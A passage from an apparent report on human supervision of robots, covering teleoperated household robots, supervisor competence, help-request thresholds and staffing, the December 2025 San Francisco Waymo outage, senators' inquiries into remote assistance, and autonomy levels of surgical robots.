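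Only a minority of the trainees Beane studied became competent with the robot. They specialised in robotic technique early, at the expense of general training, practised on simulators, studied videos, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals officially discouraged some of this. In these cases, surgeons were still doing the operating. If a robot did the stitching by itself, the trainee would also lose the chance to learn from the senior surgeon's stitching. Field observation can't measure how much skill a given trainee lost, but the mechanism is easy to recognise in any workplace where beginners learn by doing the simple parts.

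Researchers have tested a few remedies. In a 2006 trial, Dimitrios Stefanidis and colleagues trained novices to stitch on a keyhole surgery simulator, and those who had refresher sessions kept more of their skill over the next six months than those who had none. In the flight experiment described earlier, people monitored better after they were given back an automated task for ten minutes, but an improvement within one session doesn't show that a skill will last for years. For endoscopists, the Polish researchers could only call for studies of how to prevent the loss. A clinic could switch the software off one day a week, but its endoscopists might then miss adenomas in that day's patients. It would be safer to start by having them practise on recorded examinations with known results.

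### What is a 1X Expert expert in?

The robotics company 1X sells a household humanoid called NEO. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) told buyers they could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it didn't know. The company's product page, *NEO*, advertises that the Expert can "remotely supervise" the robot.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the service, reports that in practice an employee in the United States puts on a virtual-reality headset and steers the robot's movements. While this lasts, the Expert is doing the housework by remote control. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person steered every movement. NEO took over a minute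 to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

1X's job advertisements suggest what its operators have to know. In *Robot Operator (Part-time)*, the company asked for a high school diploma but no technical experience, offered full training, and set 12-hour shifts, some overnight. In a newer advertisement, *Operator, Data Collection (Swing Shift)*, it offers $28 to $51 an hour for an entry-level job and asks for enough technical experience to troubleshoot problems. Recruits for both jobs start by collecting data to train the robot's software and later provide support in customers' homes. Neither advertisement uses the title "Expert", so 1X may set a higher standard for its Experts.

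If these operators become the Experts, their expertise is in the robot, particularly in moving it with a headset. That is probably enough for folding towels, which most adults know how to do and where mistakes do little harm. 1X has also blocked cooking at first, which limits the harm a mistake can do. But an operator who tidies a kitchen counter may put a week's pills where the owner can't find them, or leave a door open when the cat isn't allowed out. Avoiding such mistakes takes knowledge of the household, which the owner has and the operator doesn't. An owner with a headset can also steer NEO, but would then still have to put time into the chores the robot was bought to do.

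Expert mode reduces the household's privacy. The operator looks through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about an adult's eye level. SMARTmania reports that the owner has to schedule each session and then let the operator in, and that lights at the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people, but the operator could still read letters left on a table. Owners can also mark rooms such as the bathroom as off limits, but NEO then can't clean them.

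Recordings remain after a session ends. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, wants owners' data to improve the product and concedes that a security breach is always possible. Owners can opt out of sharing data for product improvement, and 1X says it neither sells the data nor uses it to build profiles of them, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. SMARTmania describes a case in which consent and contracts did not protect people. In 2020, test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of people who had agreed to data collection. Workers in Venezuela hired to label the pictures shared some in closed social-media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet.

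The service has barely begun. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, announced full-scale production in Hayward, California. The company gave its own staff priority for the first robots, which they test at home. It promised to deliver robots to some customers in 2026 and to others later. Buyers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

1X expects to need Experts less as its software improves. In January 2026 it introduced a model that generates a short video of a task and converts it into movements, but the model needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of motion. Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports that Børnich has said remote operation will never disappear, partly because it has other uses. When he travels, he steers a NEO to attend meetings at the company.

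### What to put in a competence requirement

If a law required "an expert" to supervise a household robot, the manufacturer might be able to comply by giving anyone that title. Besides any formal qualifications, a useful requirement should specify four things that an inspector can check.

The first is knowledge. The employer can work out what the supervisor needs to know from the decisions the supervisor will make. For the parcel arm, the list would include recognising dangerous goods, the arm's most common faults and how each looks on camera, what the gripper does when someone presses stop, and whom to call in that building. If several people share the work, the list should name who covers each item. Knowledge of the robot also goes out of date when the manufacturer changes the software, so the employer should retrain supervisors after an update that alters how the robot fails.

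Supervisors also need practice with failures, including some they haven't seen before. A test of this skill should include normal runs as well as failures, because otherwise someone who stopped the robot every time would get full marks. Suppose a candidate watches 100 recordings, 20 of which lead to a harmful error, without knowing the proportion. The examiner can then measure both how many of the errors the candidate catches and how often the candidate intervenes wrongly. Twenty failures give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate, since a score of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Pooling results from many supervisors would give the employer a much better estimate for the arrangement as a whole. Even that estimate may be too high for a quiet night shift, for the same reason as the simulator results discussed earlier.

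A rule requiring recent experience should count the failures a supervisor has handled, in service or in a simulator, because a supervisor can spend a thousand hours beside a good robot without handling any. Pilots in the United States are subject to a similar rule and may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Nobody has established the right interval for most jobs supervising robots. An employer could retest supervisors after one, three and six months, see when their scores begin to drop, and schedule refresher sessions before then.

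Finally, the supervisor needs the authority to stop the robot without asking anyone. A warehouse supervisor who must call a manager before stopping the belt may lose two minutes while a parcel is smoking. Formal permission won't help much if the employer cuts a bonus for every stoppage, so the requirement should also protect people who stop the robot in good faith and turn out to be wrong. The employer still needs to record these false alarms and review them with the supervisor. It also needs to teach supervisors when stopping the robot is dangerous, such as when its arm would drop whatever it is holding.

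## Robots that call for help, and how many robots one person can serve

Robots that call for help let one person serve many of them instead of watching one. This fails if a robot doesn't detect that it needs help, because even a well-trained supervisor can't correct an error they don't know about. It also fails if everyone is busy when the robot calls.

### From doubt to a question

Suppose the parcel arm picks up a box with a torn label. A request for help then has five steps:

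1. The software estimates its uncertainty. It gives chute 14 a probability of 0.55 and chute 19 a probability of 0.40.
2. It compares the higher figure with a threshold. The engineers have set the arm to act alone only at 0.90 or above.
3. The arm stops or slows, so that the problem doesn't grow while it waits.
4. It sends a question with the context a person needs: a picture of the label, the two likely chutes and the addresses they serve.
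5. If nobody answers within two minutes, the arm falls back to a safe stop. It puts the box on a side shelf and moves on to the next one.

A robot can also request help without estimating a probability. Sidaoui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. One is an event, such as losing a sensor's data or failing to find a path for the arm, and the other is a measurement that crosses a threshold the designer sets by experiment.

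Robotaxis go through much the same steps, but the third step is harder for them because a car can't always stop harmlessly. Waymo's cars keep making driving decisions while they wait. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, they may also request help with an ambiguous scene when they could confidently proceed without it. This precaution takes little effort as long as agents are free to respond.

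The second step raises a statistical problem because a model may report a probability of 0.90 for answers that are right only 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.90 therefore doesn't by itself guarantee any particular level of accuracy.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. Allen Ren and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their system, KnowNo, a language model suggests several possible next actions and gives each a probability. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot has at least two candidate actions, and microwaving the metal bowl could start a fire.

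To set the threshold, engineers collect cases typical of the robot's work, and a person marks the correct action in each. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct action, so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90. With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.30. With the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal one at 0.40, two actions remain, so the robot asks. With the plastic bowl at 0.92 and the metal one at 0.05, only one remains and the robot goes ahead. (If no action remained, it should ask then too.)

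The 90th score works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, and whenever it is, the correct action is among those the robot keeps. In general, with *n* cases and an error target of *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

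The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A bad model produces high scores, which raise the threshold, so the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often.

A stricter target needs more cases. For a 1% target, the threshold is the 99th score, the largest. For 0.5%, the threshold would be the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every action and always ask for help. To promise an error rate of 1 in 5,000, the break-even rate in the earlier example, engineers would need at least 4,999 marked cases.

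The promise is also weaker than it sounds in three ways. First, it is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the engineers might have collected, and the true rate for any one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Second, it is an average over tasks. A robot could be right about cups 99% of the time and bowls 60% of the time and still meet its target, so if mistakes with bowls are the dangerous ones, bowls need their own threshold. Third, when several actions remain, a person chooses between them and can choose wrongly, as the Waymo agent did about the Austin school bus. If the robot asks in 40% of cases and the person answers 5% of those wrongly, that adds up to two percentage points of error.

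The chance of an error also grows with the length of the task. If a robot makes ten independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps.

### Errors that raise no question

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose engineers calibrate the parcel arm in June, when most parcels are cardboard boxes, and by December half of them are shiny plastic bags. The threshold is still based mostly on boxes, so the arm may misjudge one bag in three while its records show the same 10% target. The calculation includes no check that would alert anyone to the problem. A software update can also break the guarantee.

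A robot that is confidently wrong never asks for help, even if conditions stay the same. Sidaoui and colleagues give the example of a laser sensor that doesn't detect a transparent obstacle. The robot registers no uncertainty because its data show a clear path. The guarantee permits such errors, since the 10% it allows can consist entirely of cases in which the only remaining action was wrong and the robot took it.

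A crash on 8 May 2026 may have been an example of this. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondhand account of a recall filing, describes an officer waving a Waymo to a stop at a junction. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. If the software treated the clear junction as permission to go, it registered no uncertainty that could have triggered a call for help.

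Engineers have been developing separate failure detectors to find some of these errors. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Chen Xu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on successful runs, so that they raise an alarm when a run departs from the usual pattern. The detector in *SAFE*, by Qiao Gu and colleagues (2025), instead reads the internal signals of a large robot-control model and estimates whether the robot is about to fail, including at tasks the detector was not trained on.

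Both groups use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, but they calibrate it on successful runs. This can limit false alarms to, for example, no more than 5% of successful runs. It doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of failures, so an operator still has to measure the catch rate on real failures.

Another remedy is to let a person step in unprompted. In tests on automated jigsaw puzzles, Sidaoui and colleagues' system did better when the person could also intervene at will than when they only answered requests. But the person had to follow the robot's work, which limits how many robots they can serve. Having a person check a random sample of the robot's confident decisions, perhaps one in 200, takes less of their time. This won't prevent the errors with the parcels in question, but it will show whether the error rate above the confidence threshold has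 changed since June.

### When a question is worth asking

A robot that asks for help more readily catches more errors, but each question takes up someone's time. The right threshold for asking depends on how burdensome a question is compared with an error. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) quantifies this trade-off in a simulated shop, where a robot moved objects from shelves to a bin and some objects were behind obstacles. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask a person to fetch it by remote control. The person watched every attempt the robot made and could interrupt it.

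The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 if it failed. A request for help earned 1 point, and an interrupted attempt earned nothing. If the robot succeeds with probability *q* and nobody interrupts, an attempt earns an average of 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 4 points. This is more than the 1 point for asking only when *q* is above 5/7, about 71%.

A robot should ask for help more often when its supervisor is wary and tends to interrupt than when its supervisor trusts it. If the supervisor stops half of the robot's attempts, whatever their chance of success, an attempt earns half as much on average, and the robot should ask unless *q* is above 6/7, about 86%.

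Mangalindan and colleagues built a robot that makes this adjustment. It can't observe the person's trust directly, so it infers whether trust is high or low from events such as an interruption. A first experiment suggested that most people interrupted more when trust was low, particularly at obstructed shelves, and that the robot could raise their trust by asking for help at those shelves. In a second experiment, a robot that took trust into account scored better than one that ignored it.

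The result applies most directly to a person who works with one robot for a while. A Waymo agent answers one car and then another, so a car has little chance to learn how much that agent trusts it. Raising trust this way is also risky. A supervisor who sees a robot ask sensible questions may conclude that it will always ask when it needs help, and stop looking for the errors it doesn't detect.

### How many robots can one person serve?

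Researchers at Brigham Young University, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, worked out a simple formula for this in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. After serving one robot, the person can serve others until the first one needs attention again. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and the first robot adds one:

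robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an arm works for ten minutes between questions and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 600/30 + 1 = 21 arms.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the person never rests. It also leaves out the time a person needs to understand a new scene, unless the interaction time includes it. In a 2008 paper on controlling several drones, Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the formula, including the wait caused by an operator who has lost track of the situation. This lowers the number of robots one person can serve.

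For a large fleet, it is easier to calculate how many people are busy at once. This is the number of robots times the time an answer takes, divided by the time between one robot's questions. If 1,000 robots each ask a question every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds, about 4 people are busy at once (1,000 × 30 / 7,200). If each robot asks every five minutes, the number rises to 100 (1,000 × 30 / 300), or 24 times as many.

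Hiring exactly as many people as are busy on average leads to long waits, because questions arrive irregularly. The table applies the standard formula for telephone queues to the fleet that needs about four people. The calculation assumes that questions arrive at random and that answer times vary widely around 30 seconds.

| People on duty | Share of questions that have to wait | Average wait, over all questions |
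|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 16% | Under 2 seconds |

Seven people therefore give 1,000 robots excellent service, at about 143 robots each. But suppose a shared problem makes every robot need help after five minutes of work. Seven people can answer only 14 questions a minute. Although the staffing ratio hasn't changed, only about 70 robots are now working at any moment, and more than 900 are waiting, each for over an hour. The telephone formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes that robots need help independently of one another.

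### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026 Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that the fleet has since grown to more than 3,800, so the ratio is out of date unless Waymo has added agents at the same rate.

The ratio of vehicles to agents isn't a measured workload, so it doesn't support either of the conclusions people have drawn from it, that the cars hardly need help or that Waymo has too few staff. The 3,000 vehicles include any that are charging, under repair or parked. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing, and who may spend an hour on one event. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, other agents answer only the kinds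 of question they are certified to answer, and some of these are as simple as whether a car is clean. The software also resolves most requests before they take up an agent's time.

An outsider can infer little from the ratio about how often the cars need help. If all 70 agents each answered a question every 30 seconds without a break, they could answer about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles and provide about 400,000 rides a week, so the agents could handle a question about every three miles, or three or four per ride. The ratio would be the same if the cars needed an answer only every 300 miles and the agents were idle most of the time. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how many requests reach an agent and how long each one takes.

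Waymo says that it sets staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, and that its cars request help less often per mile than before. Both claims are plausible, but an operator that bases its staffing on ordinary days may still have too few people on a day when most of its cars in one city need help with the same problem.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The robotaxis stranded in that outage, mentioned earlier, are the best-documented case of many robots calling for help at once.

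Waymo explained three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars sometimes send a person a request to confirm what they plan to do at a dark traffic light. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the outage, but the outage caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was much smaller.

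At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the cars had coped well with the December power outage at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said that more cars sent requests for help as the outage continued into the evening, and longer response times left some stopped at junctions. Just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stoppages. The stoppage count includes only stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only about 800 entered the area, so its figure must count stoppages.

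The workload formula suggests that this could easily happen. If all 800 cars had been in the area together and each answer took 30 seconds, one question from each car about every six minutes would have kept all 70 agents busy. A taxi in a district without power can easily meet a dark traffic signal more often than that. The agents also served other cities, and some could not answer every kind of question.

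The stopped cars then created more work for people. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted this with the 30-second limit in a new state law. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. SFCTA reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

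CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to the loss of mobile coverage, which cut the cars off from their base, rather than to the queue. The two causes could have combined, but Waymo blamed too many requests, both at the time and under questioning, and CBS also reports the company's statement that its system was overwhelmed. In the days after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed three possible explanations, which he described as speculation: lost communications, software that rejected whatever the agents suggested, and poor handling of the queue. He thought a bad system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much longer than a lack of staff alone would.

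Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which is one reason for this. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first doesn't help, and A may soon send another request. Agents need to know which car to free first, and they can't get that from a system that treats every request separately.

The cars' fallback was poor. Smith has argued for years that stopping in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, shouldn't count as the "minimal risk condition" that a fully driverless car must be able to reach. He suggests that a car that does this while waiting for advice arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, which relies on a person to take over. In the terms used here, such a car hasn't reached a safe stop, because even if its passenger is safe, waiting does serious harm to a patient in the ambulance behind it.

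Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure." That seems right if the cars requested help as designed and nobody had planned for so many requests. But having the cars request help at dark traffic signals, and wait in the road for a response, was also a design decision.

### How to prepare for a surge

Waymo has since reduced the number of questions its cars ask. Jain told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an agent. This is a good solution when many cars need the same answer, because one person who confirms that a district has lost power can answer the question for 800 cars.

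It also removes a check, whose value depends on how often agents refused permission. If they approved 9,999 requests in 10,000, the check mostly caused delay. If they refused one in 50 because of something the car had missed, such as an officer directing traffic in the dark, the cars will now make some of those errors. Waymo must have these figures in its logs but hasn't published them.

Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants more staff in reserve. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she called for federal rules that ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that less human involvement would make the service safer. He said the cars could have pulled over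 without a mobile connection, but regulators had required one.

Riggs and Cummings disagree less than it appears if their proposals apply to different questions. Cars shouldn't need a person to tell them to get out of the road, and on that question Riggs has the better argument. But Cummings is right that cars will still sometimes request help, such as when a fire engine is blocked or a car can't find anywhere to pull over, and those requests need a person quickly. Reserve staff are expensive because an operator pays them through many quiet weeks, and people brought in from other work are useful only if their certificates are current.

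An operator can also reduce the number of robots in service. Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will withdraw cars from service, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre if necessary. Withdrawing cars works best early, because a car that has finished its trip at 4 p.m. can drive to a depot, while one stuck in a jam at 6 p.m. needs help to leave.

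Finally, staff can answer the most urgent request first instead of the oldest. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it was introducing a form of triage. For this to work, each request has to include the facts that make it urgent, for example that the car is in a live lane and its microphones are picking up a siren.

None of these measures has been through a comparable public test with published figures. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. A festival crowd causes different problems from a power cut, so the July gridlock doesn't show whether the December remedy works. An operator could test the remedy in a drill that replays the requests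 of 20 December to its current software and staff.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His staff published the findings as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). As mentioned earlier, all seven refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Their reasons differed:

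- Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its software.
- May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and that companies measure it differently, so a comparison could mislead.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that it has procedures to support its trucks.
- Motional gave a breakdown instead of a rate. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests real progress with obstacles, but the total could have risen or fallen.

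The objection about comparability is fair, but a regulator could answer it by defining a request and asking every company to use that definition. Secrecy is harder to justify after the San Francisco outage. Waymo also claimed that its number of stoppages was a trade secret, and according to The Voice of San Francisco it disclosed the number only after a judge reprimanded it. The company still declined to tell the city how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per operating vehicle. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo described the cases of blocked emergency vehicles as a "small number of instances."

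The companies were more open about communication delay, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent.

| Company | One-way delay | Location of remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California |
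| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Markey's staff see serious risks in this range and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies reply that their software drives the vehicle throughout and will not follow advice that has become unsafe. Their argument is the stronger one for most requests for help. If a car is stopped at a closed road, it makes no difference whether the picture reaches the agent in a seventh or a quarter of a second. The argument does not cover Tesla, whose staff sometimes steer the car, and Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

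The total time from request to answer matters much more, but companies have disclosed little about it. Waymo says the average is "a matter of seconds," but an average can be short even when a few waits are very long. If 99 cars in 100 get an answer in 5 seconds and the last one waits ten minutes, the average is about 11 seconds. For cases like a car blocking a fire station, the useful figures are the longest waits and the number of cars waiting at once.

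Like Aurora's trucks, cars from Nuro, Motional, Waymo and Zoox are supposed to reach a safe state by themselves if they lose contact with remote staff. This is better evidence of sensible design than of dependence on people, provided that the vehicle can get out of the way, which some in San Francisco could not do. Markey's staff take it as an admission that the vehicles depend on people.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. No other company has a similar policy, though Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting a licence. Markey's staff call Waymo's practice an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo answers that these agents learn the local road rules, never drive the cars and leave the most complex events to colleagues in the United States. It also says that it retrains all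 agents every six months.

An American licence would show that an agent once passed a test on American road rules, but not that the agent can read a confusing scene from a few camera images. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan. One case can't settle whether location matters, and Waymo publishes no error rates for its centres. A test on recordings of school buses, police officers and closed roads would check the ability to read such scenes, wherever the agent works.

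According to the letters, Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Speed is valuable when cars are waiting, but an agent who is judged on it has a reason to answer "No" to an unclear picture instead of watching for another three seconds. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake, which gives agents a reason to be careful, as long as the company discovers the mistake.

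Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks, while May Mobility's work for under seven hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. May Mobility's schedule looks safer for staff who spend much of a shift waiting, because people's attention declines quickly, but neither company has published the error rates needed to check this.

### Parcels can wait

A parcel arm can use the same kind of software and remote staff with much less risk, because an unanswered request for help does little harm. The arm puts the box with the torn label on its side shelf and continues with other parcels. If the shelf holds 20 boxes and the arm sets one aside every five minutes, it can work for 100 minutes before it needs anyone.

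This means the warehouse needs fewer people. With five people for 1,000 arms that each ask for help every two hours, most questions have to wait, but an average wait of 22 seconds does almost no harm. The warehouse has no reason to pay for a sixth and seventh person. It can also set a cautious threshold, so that an arm asks whenever two chutes are plausible, because a question takes half a minute of someone's time and a misrouted parcel may take up an hour. A taxi operator that set such a cautious threshold would risk leaving many cars waiting in the streets.

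Requests for help from parcel arms can still surge. If a large retailer changes its packaging overnight, every arm that handles its parcels may start requesting help at once, and the shelves will all fill at the same time. The arms then stop and a truck is late, which is expensive but rarely dangerous. A smoking box can be dangerous, so an arm that detects one should stop the belt and sound an alarm in the building before it joins any queue for help.

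## Surgery, blood drawing and therapy: supervision where the patient bears the risk

Unlike a misrouted parcel, a patient halfway through an operation can't wait long for help. Medical robots have unusually well-qualified supervisors, usually licensed professionals who could do the task alone. They are more likely than most supervisors to recognise an error, but they have no more time to stop it. The tasks vary widely in length, as scissors cut a duct in under a second, a robot draws blood in a few minutes, and therapy for an autistic child goes on for weeks.

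### Most surgical robots replace nobody

The editorial *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known scale of autonomy for surgical robots, with six levels modelled on those for cars. The right-hand column of this table adds the nearest form of supervision for each level.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Nearest form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
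| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Performs the task | None |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the instrument | Performs the task | None |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses where, starts the robot, watches and intervenes | Continuous monitoring |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves a strategy | Prior approval |
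| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee | Continuous monitoring or on-call assistance |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation | Nothing | None |

At Level 2, the surgeon watches the robot stitch and steps in when necessary. At Level 3, the surgeon approves a strategy, and the robot can then work without close oversight. Reducing oversight is reasonable only if the patient's body stays as it was when the surgeon approved the strategy. A clamped thigh bone stays in place, but a loop of bowel can shift as the patient breathes.

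Nearly all the surgical robots in hospitals are instruments that a surgeon controls, so they don't replace anyone. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Level 1, the lowest level of autonomy on their own scale, covers every robot under the surgeon's continuous control. This level includes 42 of the 49 robots (86%), among them the da Vinci, the best-known console robot. Four robots were at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher.

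The three Level 3 robots mill bone for joint implants, position needles for prostate biopsies and remove hair follicles for transplants. Each plans the procedure for the individual patient, and the surgeon decides whether the robot should carry it out. All three had clinical testing data, compared with 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1.

Researchers disagree on how to assign the levels. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the machine removes the tissue while the surgeon only supervises. But Yang and colleagues reserve Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, and neither machine makes any once a surgeon has settled the plan, so the lower rating fits better. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* lists suturing among the abilities of the Level 3 robots, although none of the three sutures. Lee and colleagues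 themselves warn that a level doesn't measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

The main soft-tissue robots to reach the American market since then are also under a surgeon's control. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA cleared Medtronic's system in late 2025 and has since authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava. *FDA clears CMR Surgical's Versius Plus robot* (Law, 2025) reports that Versius Plus was cleared for gallbladder removal. The surgeon works the instruments of all three from a console. A table-mounted robot from Revolve Surgical also operates under the surgeon's direct control, according to MassRobotics' *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical robot*. This list covers only systems that made the news, so it may miss a more autonomous one that attracted less attention.

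Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). A patient in the US who agrees to "robotic surgery" is very probably agreeing to have a surgeon operate using a robot.

### Eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, July 2025) describes a robot that carried out one phase of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. In this phase, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. The researchers divided the work into 17 tasks, such as gripping the gallbladder, placing a clip and cutting.

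The robot's software has two layers. A planner examines the camera images and issues an instruction in ordinary language, which may be the next task or a correction. A second model turns the instruction into arm movements. The researchers trained the system on more than 16,000 demonstrations, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. Some of these showed how to recover from a poor position.

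The robot completed the phase on all eight gallbladders. It took longer than a human surgeon, but its results were comparable to an expert's, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*. But eight successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. A robot with a 30% failure rate would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

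ZME Science also reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, or nearly 50 times in all. This ability is valuable, but it would make supervision harder. A surgeon would see the robot go slightly wrong several times in each operation and have to judge very quickly whether it was about to recover. Taking over every time would lose most of the robot's benefit, but always waiting would let a serious error through. Waiting is also riskier here than in the tunnel experiment described earlier, where a stuck robot did no damage.

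Kim and colleagues report that the robot worked without human intervention, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary for machine-learning readers, says that humans gave it routine help. That help probably included changing the instruments, since a da Vinci arm can't attach its own scissors.

The headline in ZME Science also overstates the work by calling it a full operation. In a patient, a surgeon first has to expose the duct and the artery, and afterwards separate the gallbladder from the liver. Borgioli and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy*, automated some of that separation, with one arm stretching the gallbladder while the other cut. They too used pig livers outside the body. Organs on a bench don't move with breathing or bleed, so neither experiment tested the emergencies in which a supervising surgeon would matter most.

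In 2022 an older robot from the same Johns Hopkins University laboratory, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), performed keyhole surgery on a live pig, New Atlas recounts. It stitched two ends of bowel together, following a plan that an operator had selected from several the software proposed.

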